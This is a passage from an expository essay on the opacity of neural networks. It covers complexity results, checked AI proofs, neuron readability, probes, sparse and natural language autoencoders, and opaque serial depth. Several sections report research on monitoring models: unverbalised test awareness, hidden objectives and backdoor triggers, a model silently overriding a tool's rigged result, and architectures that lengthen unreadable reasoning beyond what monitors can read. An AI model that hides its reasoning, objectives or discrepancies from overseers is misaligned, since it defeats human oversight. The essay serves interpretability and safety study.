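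The question is also easy for a linear model, such as a table that adds and subtracts points. The computer ranks the possible changes by how many points each would add, then makes the largest changes first until the total passes the cut-off. This works because each feature contributes the same number of points regardless of the others. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the rest, so there may be no fixed ranking. With 30 features, trying every combination would take about a billion runs of the network.

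Barceló and colleagues proved that the question is NP-complete for neural networks. A proposed answer is easy to check by running the network on the changed input, but a method that always found the answer in polynomial time would imply that P = NP. Most experts think P ≠ NP, though nobody had proved it by late November 2026, when Aaronson put its probability at 96 percent.

The table gives their results for three questions. The tree-like models are a class of decision diagrams that includes decision trees.

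| Question | Tree-like models | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most *k* features alter the result? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Can at most *k* features guarantee the result by themselves? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

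Computer scientists generally believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still. Of the three model types, neural networks are never the easiest to answer questions about, but whether trees or linear models are easier depends on the question. The bank's tree suggests why finding the shortest sufficient reason can be difficult. A low income and a missed payment guarantee a refusal, and the applicant can see this by following the path. A low income and a new address also guarantee a refusal, but no path tests only those two features.

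These results describe the hardest cases, and many real networks may be easier to analyse. They also concern how much computation it takes to find an answer, not whether a person can understand it. Barceló and colleagues present their measure as a way to test common beliefs about interpretability, not as the right definition of it.

The smallest change may also produce an impossible input, such as an applicant aged 20 with 30 years at work. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that must stay within realistic data, which a second model identifies. If this second model is a neural network, it determines how hard it is to find an explanation, even when the model being explained is a simple tree. A bank that asks for realistic explanations could therefore lose some of the benefit of using a readable model.

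### Is size enough to make a model opaque?

Søgaard tries to identify which properties of neural networks make them opaque. He distinguishes inference-opacity, where experts cannot say why a network generally gives the outputs it does, from training-opacity, where they cannot say how its parameters arose from the training data. He considers five properties: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, instrumentality (parameters with no defined meaning) and incrementality (training on successive small batches of examples). He tests each property by adding it to a transparent model, such as a small decision tree, and checking whether the model becomes opaque.

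Only size passes the test for inference-opacity. Small decision trees are easy to understand even though they are nonlinear, and small classifiers are easy to understand even if they use continuous probabilities, but a tree with a million nested conditions is hard to understand. Only incrementality passes the test for training-opacity, because the final parameters usually depend on the order of the examples. Even a network with two parameters can be training-opaque if nobody recorded that order. Søgaard concludes that making a network linear or discrete will not make it transparent unless it also becomes much smaller. A network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 after 95 percent were removed.

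But a very large model, like the diagnostic tree with a million endpoints, may need only a few steps to reach one answer. Søgaard can reply that his definition concerns why a model gives its outputs in general, not in a single case. Rule 30 is a harder case for him. A table with eight entries defines it completely, yet nobody knows how to explain the value of a distant cell except by calculating the rows before it. Søgaard attributes the difficulty of long chains of rules to model size, but Rule 30 uses the same eight entries in every row. Many neural networks also reuse the same weights at each step.

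Søgaard also hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. ARC's 432-parameter network seems to count against this, because ARC's researchers do not fully understand it. He could reply that a network with 432 parameters is not small, but the hypothesis would then cover very few useful models.

His argument about instrumentality is also weaker than it looks. To show that a hidden variable can be harmless, he imagines a decision tree that uses mass, calculated from volume and density. But mass is easy to understand because people already have the concept. A fairer test would add a variable that no existing concept describes.

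### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs are an unusually clear example of computational opacity because every statement in them has an exact meaning. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check line by line. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that it has passed several independent checks. Alpöge also tried to produce a version in ordinary prose, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

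A formal proof's length is only part of what makes it hard to follow. Claude also translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and the result was 13 million lines long, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). But mathematicians already had the 129-page original, which specialists have understood for decades. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is of similar length, and mathematicians have no comparable summary of it.

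The proofs of VP ≠ VNP are an intermediate case. Anthropic published a 70-page paper and about 73,000 lines of Lean, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*. Two days later, no mathematician had checked the proof by hand, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026). Aaronson, a specialist in the field, could already describe the broad plan of both companies' proofs, but said he understood little beyond that. Each proof seems to compress something in a highly nontrivial way and then apply diagonalization, an old technique for constructing an object that differs from everything on a list.

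When Lean accepts a proof, the formal conclusion follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a bug (Lean has had at least one). Aaronson considers this a much higher standard of correctness than journals normally require. Other mathematicians can therefore use VP ≠ VNP in their work without reading the proof.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem with an easily missed error. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake would soon be noticed, because no proof of the statement could pass the check. Accidentally making a statement too easy to prove would be worse.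 If someone added two conditions that cannot both hold, Lean would accept a proof of almost any conclusion, and the theorem would be correct but would not apply to any case.

A reader therefore has to check the statement and the definitions behind it, but not the proof. This is usually much less work, but it can still be a lot. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The file containing its statement imports more than 250,000 lines, of which about 5,600 contain the essential definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. The post describes the fact that the proof worked as the best evidence for them, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

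Sometimes the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not include the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled. The argument that checkable output makes an opaque system less risky therefore holds only if someone has read and understood the formal statement.

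Even with the right statement, a successful check doesn't show why the theorem is true or where else the method might work. Complexity theorists know of several "barriers", proofs that certain kinds of argument cannot settle certain questions. Aaronson expected there to be an explanation of how the VP ≠ VNP proofs get around one of these barriers, but he couldn't yet give it. This matters for the larger problem of P versus NP because researchers need to know which parts of the method might carry over. Tom Gur of Cambridge said that more study is needed on which problems the new techniques apply to (张, 2026, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*).

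The October papers are an early example of how hard it can be for specialists to extract such an explanation. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. On his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson (2026) published some of her comments. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results, and the properties of one component were scattered across the text. She got a usable description of the component by asking an AI model to combine those properties.

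People have already made some AI-generated mathematics easier to follow. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network with the lowest total weight. An AI model generated the main ideas. The researchers verified the argument and then simplified it.

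## Internal representations that people cannot read

Researchers have to work out what a neural network's activations stand for, if they stand for anything, whereas each line of a Lean proof has an exact meaning, even when the proof has 17 million lines.

The layers of a language model share a running list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer reads the list and adds to the numbers in it. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons, each of which adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by how strongly the neuron is active. Understanding a neuron therefore requires finding out which inputs activate it and what it contributes.

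Early attempts to label neurons went badly. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes two results from 2023. Anthropic scored neurons in a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI found that about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, which means that they respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, from an image network, was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

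### Three features in two numbers

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code". In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda says the concept of a feature is fuzzy and best explained by examples.

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is French, contains code or is a poem. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

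- French: (1, 0)
- Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Poem: (−0.5, −0.87)

The state is the sum of the directions of whichever features are present. A feature's reading is the result of multiplying each number in the state by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the products. A French text that is neither code nor a poem gives the state (1, 0). The readings are then 1 for French and −0.5 each for code and poetry, so a later layer that ignores negative readings correctly detects only French.

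A French text with code in it gives the state (0.5, 0.87). The values read from that state are 0.5 for French, 0.5 for code and −1 for poem. These values still show which features are present, but French and code each appear half as strong as they are. If all three features are present, the directions cancel out and the state is (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. The scheme therefore works only if the features rarely occur together. A state with thousands of numbers instead of two has room for far more features, and most pairs interfere much less.

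Neither number in this example represents a single feature. The first is 1 for French and −0.5 for both code and poems. A person who looked at each number separately would find it polysemantic, although the network represents three ordinary properties.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Cammarata, who helped establish the case for superposition, now thinks it was mostly a misreading. The original evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also did a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction counts as a "pole".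 He estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He attributes much of the remaining irregularity to how neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a related Qwen model each time it ran, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since even a vague description such as "American place names" would often be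 enough to pick out a passage about Colorado. In a harder test, the second model predicted a neuron's activity token by token, and its predictions replaced the real values. Where the neuron was strongly active, this reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage from switching it off.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two unrelated kinds of question, about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

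These results are strong evidence against the claim that single neurons rarely have a describable role, at least in the open models researchers have studied. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the findings hold for those companies' unpublished architectures. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages also depend on how much weak activity is ignored and on what counts as "one thing". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

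Even if people could read individual neurons, that would not let them read the residual stream. A large model has many more neurons than the stream has numbers, so the neurons' contributions to the stream have to overlap, like the three features in the plane. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most tools for reading activations therefore work on the stream.

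### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input. To build one for French, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand texts, saves the activation from one layer for each text, and labels each text as French or not. A program then finds a weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for French texts and low for the rest. The researcher tests the probe on texts that weren't used to fit it.

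In the two-number example, a probe with weights 1 and 0 and a cut-off of 0.25 detects French correctly for seven of the eight combinations of features, failing only when all three are present. It would work this well even if nobody knew that the other two features existed.

Probes work well when there are good labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried to detect harmful text with single neurons, which need no further training. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The main limitation of probes is that they need labels, so researchers can only probe for properties that somebody has thought of.

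A probe can also score well without detecting the property it was trained to find. If an activation has 3,072 numbers, a weighted sum with a cut-off can normally separate any 3,073 examples into two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score on the examples used for fitting is little evidence that the probe has found the property. If all the French texts in a dataset are also formal letters, a probe meant to detect French may detect formality instead. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, since the network may store it in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

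### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for features without using labels. It turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Each feature has its own direction, as in the two-number example. Lindsey, Conerly and colleagues write in *Scaling Laws for Dictionary Learning* that training minimises a weighted combination of the squared error of the rebuilt activation and a penalty on the total strength of the features.

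The penalty matters because more than one list can produce the same activation. The activation (0.5, 0.87) could come from French and code at strength 1 each, with no poem, or from French and code at 1.5 each and poem at 0.5, because adding the same amount to all three leaves the activation unchanged. The total strength is 2 in the first case and 3.5 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. This is a reasonable guess if features are usually absent, but it is wrong whenever the list with the larger total is the true one.

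After training, a person or a language model proposes a label for each feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. Researchers can then trace how the labelled features affect one another and the output, in a diagram called an attribution graph. Anthropic used one to investigate a case in which a user asked its model Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model was reading the question, and it outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result.

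It is harder to say how much an autoencoder misses. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated the loss by replacing a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The model's predictions typically became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders may have improved since, but Lindsey and colleagues note that there is no gold standard for judging them. An autoencoder may also miss a feature entirely. In one audit of a model with a hidden objective, the autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea that connected the model's odd behaviors.

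### Translating activations into text

Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in ordinary prose instead of as a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced them at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method uses two additional copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that researchers cannot check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes, so they check whether the description contains enough information to reconstruct the activation.

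Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and corrects the reconstructor's errors at the same time. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 is perfect. The measure does not require the descriptions to make sense to people, and in some early runs they degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. To prevent this, the team first trains both copies on summaries of the texts that produced the activations. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

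To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 registers that it is being tested, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses in each transcript from 16 evaluations. They counted a transcript if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. The share of transcripts counted was above 5 percent in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The share tended to fall when the researchers rewrote the test questions to look more like real requests.

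These figures are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure the probability the model assigns to being tested, because the rule of counting any of 50 tokens is arbitrary. On one evaluation, the method found awareness less often than the model's writing expressed it, because the 50 sampled tokens had mostly missed the short passage that mentioned the possibility of a test.

Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. These findings concern claims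 about the input text, which anyone can check. Users of the method mostly want to know how often the verbalizer is wrong about what the model is computing, and that rate is unknown.

Part of the problem is that the verbalizer is itself a language model and may infer things that the activation doesn't contain, which a probe is too simple to do. The two copies may also develop a private code, so that the text conveys something other than what it appears to mean. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so there is little sign of a code so far. A more immediate limitation is that each activation needs its own description of about 500 tokens, which makes the method impractical for more than around ten thousand tokens of a transcript.

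The Jacobian lens, which needs less compute, reads out single words by multiplying an activation by a fixed matrix for its layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for an improved version that more reliably brings out intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But a list of words cannot express a relation the way a sentence such as "even numbers are rewarded" can.

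### Extracting information, using it and understanding it

These are three separate claims, and each needs its own test: a tool found French in this activation, the network is using the fact that the text is French, and we understand what the network is doing. It is easy to go from one to the next without testing.

Researchers can show that information is extractable from a network's internal state by predicting it correctly for new inputs, and more accurately than the same method does with shuffled labels. This doesn't show whether the network uses the information. For example, a probe might recover applicants' postcodes from an early layer of a bank's network, but if every later weight on that information is zero, the postcode has no effect on any decision.

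To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the state and see whether the output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the description of its activation at the end of the first already referred to a rabbit. The researchers edited the description so that it referred to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When the change was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were nonsense.

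Adding anything derived from the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse", but another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number but included a line of code in the prompt that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation at one token. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no number, so the activation seems to have carried information about the reward that affected the choice. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

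A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. When the researchers replaced the entire activation at the end of the first line, Opus 4.6 still rhymed as before. The same replacement worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer in Opus.

The test of whether a person has the concept is whether they can apply it to new cases without the tool. No experiment on the network can establish whether they have it, which is a fact about the person. A user could read an accurate description of an activation and still be unable to say which other inputs would produce a similar one.

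### Do networks represent anything?

All of these tools depend on the assumption that activations are about something. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that "representation" has two meanings. In the functional sense, a pattern of activity is a representation if it has identifiable effects on behaviour. Networks clearly have representations of this kind, and the rabbit experiment is a good example. In the relational sense, a representation must correspond to something in the world that the model is about.

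Duede accepts that a network as a whole represents its subject in the relational sense, because its inputs and outputs stand for real quantities such as height in centimetres. But he thinks we have no good reason to believe the same of its individual units and weights. In a simple linear regression, nearly every term corresponds to something someone has measured. By contrast, some physicists have modelled fluids as points moving between the corners of a grid. The model reproduces large-scale flows quite well, but anyone who took the grid for the real structure of water would be badly misled. Duede thinks networks are more like this grid model than like a linear regression.

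This seems too pessimistic as a general claim. The feature in Leela Chess Zero that becomes active on squares holding an opposing knight has a specific meaning that anyone can check against the board. But Duede's warning does apply when there is nothing comparable to check against. If a network predicts a disease from genetic data and one of its features has no obvious label, the feature might track an unknown mechanism, or it might be a convenient fiction like the grid. Researchers can't tell which by studying the network alone.

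### Concepts that people may lack

People already have words for the features discussed so far, such as French, knights and rabbits. A network that has learned to do something better than any human may also rely on distinctions that nobody has made before.

Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such distinctions in AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), they extracted concepts as directions in the network's activations. They kept only those that seemed to be missing from human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. They then tried to teach these concepts to four leading grandmasters. The grandmasters attempted positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then attempted new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first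 set.

With only four players, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from practice or from getting used to AlphaZero's style. But the study suggests that people can learn a concept that originated in a network. It is much weaker evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, because the researchers had already discarded those that the weaker network could not learn.

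In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2021) defends a more radical view. She argues that deep learning now involves procedures for which people have no adequate mental representations and which do not require them. Her example is AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and never saw a human game. She calls the gap between human and machine representations "incommensurability", a term from the philosophy of science for theories that cannot both be stated in a common vocabulary. On this view, explaining a network means communicating between two ways of representing things, and there may be no faithful translation.

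The AlphaZero study counts against the strongest version of this claim, since people evidently learned something from the system's representations. The results for natural language autoencoders are more ambiguous. Their scores of 0.6 to 0.8 mean that the descriptions miss 20 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and some of that may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise this possibility, giving the example of a model that cannot state the secret trigger for a behaviour it was trained to have. But the scores were still rising slowly as training continued, which suggests that at least part of the gap comes from imperfect tools. Fazi's argument gives no way to tell how much of the gap better tools would leave.

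### Anthropic's change of priorities

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

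Researchers had earlier reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey explains Anthropic's decision partly by the difficulty of the work, but also mentions the need to investigate real incidents of misbehaviour and the concern that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

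So far, researchers have made faster progress against representational opacity than against computational opacity. A natural language autoencoder can suggest what a state contains without anyone tracing how the network produced it, but it cannot show how representations combine across layers or which algorithm the network is running. The two problems are still connected, because the best available ways to check a description are interventions and attribution graphs, which examine what the network does with the state. The description also comes from a second large network, which is itself opaque in both ways.

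Cammarata is more hopeful, concluding that if most neurons are readable as they are, researchers can study a network's mechanisms directly, with AI agents running the experiments at scale. That would remove much of the representational opacity, but it would not reduce the number of interactions between neurons. A large language model would then be more like the chess engines of the 1990s, in which a person could examine any position but could not follow the search.

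## Measuring the computation between readable states

People can read the text a language model writes as it works, but they cannot easily read its activations. How much the text helps depends on how much computation the model can do before it has to write something down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes measuring this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest run of sequential computation that passes through no readable state.

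The measure reflects the structure of the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer writes one token at a time, and for each token, information moves up through the layers from first to last. A layer can also use activations from earlier tokens, but only those that lower layers produced. A late layer's results can therefore reach an early layer only through the token the model chooses, which enters the first layer on the next pass. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the layers provide, the model has to write down some of the intermediate steps.

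The simplest measure would be the number of layers, but it is unclear what should count as a layer. Some layers involve much more sequential work than others, and a developer could describe a small rescaling step as a separate layer or as part of an adjacent one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead.

### Counting the operations

A network's computation can be drawn as a circuit, a diagram in which every node performs one simple operation and passes the result on. A node may combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to a single number. The network's depth is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that don't depend on each other can happen at the same time, so the depth is roughly the time the calculation would take on a computer with unlimited parallel hardware.

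Adding up a list of *n* numbers takes a depth of log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up, if a computer adds pairs at the same time. With eight numbers, it can add four pairs, then two pairs, then one, which takes three rounds instead of the seven needed when adding one number at a time.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron replaces a negative result with zero.

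| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply by a weight, replace negatives | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers, replace negatives | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| Output | Multiply, add four numbers | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network performs 47 operations. The final step is to mark the states a person can read. If only the input and the output are readable, the opaque serial depth is 9. If the four numbers that leave the second hidden layer are also readable, the opaque serial depth is 6, because the longest unreadable run is the 6 operations before them.

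The same network can often be drawn as several different circuits. A program might add 1,000 numbers one after another in 999 steps, but a circuit that adds them in pairs needs only 10. The definition therefore uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function *f*:

Depth(*f*) = the smallest value, over all circuits of reasonable size that compute *f*, of the longest path in the circuit

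"Reasonable" means that the circuit's size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this limit, one could replace any network with a table of every possible input and its answer, which would be fairly shallow but too large to build. The opaque serial depth of a whole system is the largest depth needed to compute any readable state from the readable states before it.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a real network is probably intractable. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted depth from the networks' own code. They did this by hand and with a program for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, treating only the tokens as readable.

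| Model | Layers | Upper bound by hand | Upper bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The program takes a few seconds, while a careful calculation by hand can take hours. Its results are about 28 percent higher than those calculated by hand because it misses some shortcuts. For example, it counts adding a constant after a long sum as an extra step, though the constant could be included in the sum.

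In the smallest model, 22 of the layers attend to at most the last 512 tokens and have a depth of 169 each. The other four attend to all the text so far and have a depth of 181 each at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens. The input and output stages add 48, so the total depth is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. Doubling the length of the text would add only 8 to this total. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth, partly because its layers are wider and the extra operations run in parallel.

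Nearly three quarters of the depth of a typical layer comes from adding up long lists of numbers, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning between tokens. The figures are more useful for comparing what a model can do with and without text. With a 1,000-token chain of thought, the smallest model could perform about 4.5 million operations in sequence, but at most 4,490 between one token and the next.

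### How depth grows in different architectures

An architecture that carries information forward in activations can run for much longer without producing anything readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated how the upper bound grows for several designs. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the number of values in an activation and *K* the number of latent reasoning steps. The example uses *L* = 50, *T* = 16,384, *D* = 4,096 and *K* = 1,000. It omits constant factors, so only large differences between the results are meaningful.

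| Architecture | Growth of the upper bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,300 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* | 197,000 |
| Latent reasoning | *K* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,300,000 |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No bound | None |

In a recurrent network, a layer passes an activation directly to the same layer at the next token. An unreadable path can therefore run along the whole text, and its depth grows in proportion to the text's length. Latent reasoning adds more depth per step. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the model feeds the activation from its last layer back into the first layer in place of a token, so each step adds the depth of a full pass through the model.

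Persistent memory can extend the unreadable path from one conversation to the next if it stores activations instead of ordinary text. Suppose an assistant reads its stored activations once a day, processes them further and stores the result. If each update has a depth of 5,000, the stored result could depend on more than 1.8 million sequential operations after a year. The number of layers and the length of each conversation don't limit this total, because it depends on how often people use the system. One could calculate a bound from the number of updates, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect it to be too high to reassure anyone.

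*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines some less clear-cut designs. One is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Two passes through 60 layers have about the same depth as one pass through 120, so a looped model need not be deeper than an ordinary one. However, a developer can easily make it deeper by adding loops.

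Looped models can also hide a much longer path of computation. Transformers store some activations from earlier tokens for use at later ones. To save memory, a looped model may share this storage between loops. The first loop at a new token can then read what the last loop produced at the previous token, so late results can return to an early stage without passing through text. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the depth then grows in proportion to the number of tokens, even if the model runs only a few loops for each one.

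Some models that look recurrent are fairly shallow. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally updates an unreadable state at every token. But a parallel calculation gives the same result, much as adding numbers in pairs gives the same sum as keeping a running total. Since the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a transformer of similar size. So do DeltaNets, a related design used in the model Kimi-K3, although their overhead is somewhat larger.

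The depth of ordinary transformers has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that in open models it has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. If developers keep increasing training compute fivefold each year and split it between model size and data as they usually have, depth would grow by about 22 percent a year, doubling every three to four years. Switching to 1,000 steps of latent reasoning would multiply depth by 1,000 at once.

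### Which states count as readable

All these figures depend on which states the analyst marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no precise definition of a readable state, and suggest two tests.

One test of a state's readability is whether an observer can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the state alone. For example, researchers can add a hint to some prompts and check whether someone who reads the chain of thought can tell which prompts had the hint. In a stricter version, researchers search for questions that the observer gets wrong. A wrong answer is evidence against readability only if the state contained the information needed for the right one.

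The other test is what training optimised the state to do. If a model learned to produce text by imitating human writing, the words probably have their usual meanings. Training that rewards correct answers weakens this argument, because the model may find other uses for the words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this effect is still small compared with that of imitation, but that much more training of this kind could change that. Researchers can check by paraphrasing the text. If the model then does much worse, it may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning, though an unfamiliar style can also hurt performance.

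Sheffield and colleagues developed the training test into a rule that a company can apply before it trains a model. They call states that pass "natural-language-rooted". The rule has three main conditions:

- The model started from training on material that people can understand, and the state began as an imitation of that material.
- The state contains only tokens that got their meaning from this training, apart from a few with a meaning people assigned, such as a marker for the end of a text.
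- Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as a different kind of data.

The last condition is needed because a developer could use a natural language autoencoder to turn activations into long stretches of text and back between passes. The system would seem to reason in English, but the text might only be a code for the activations.

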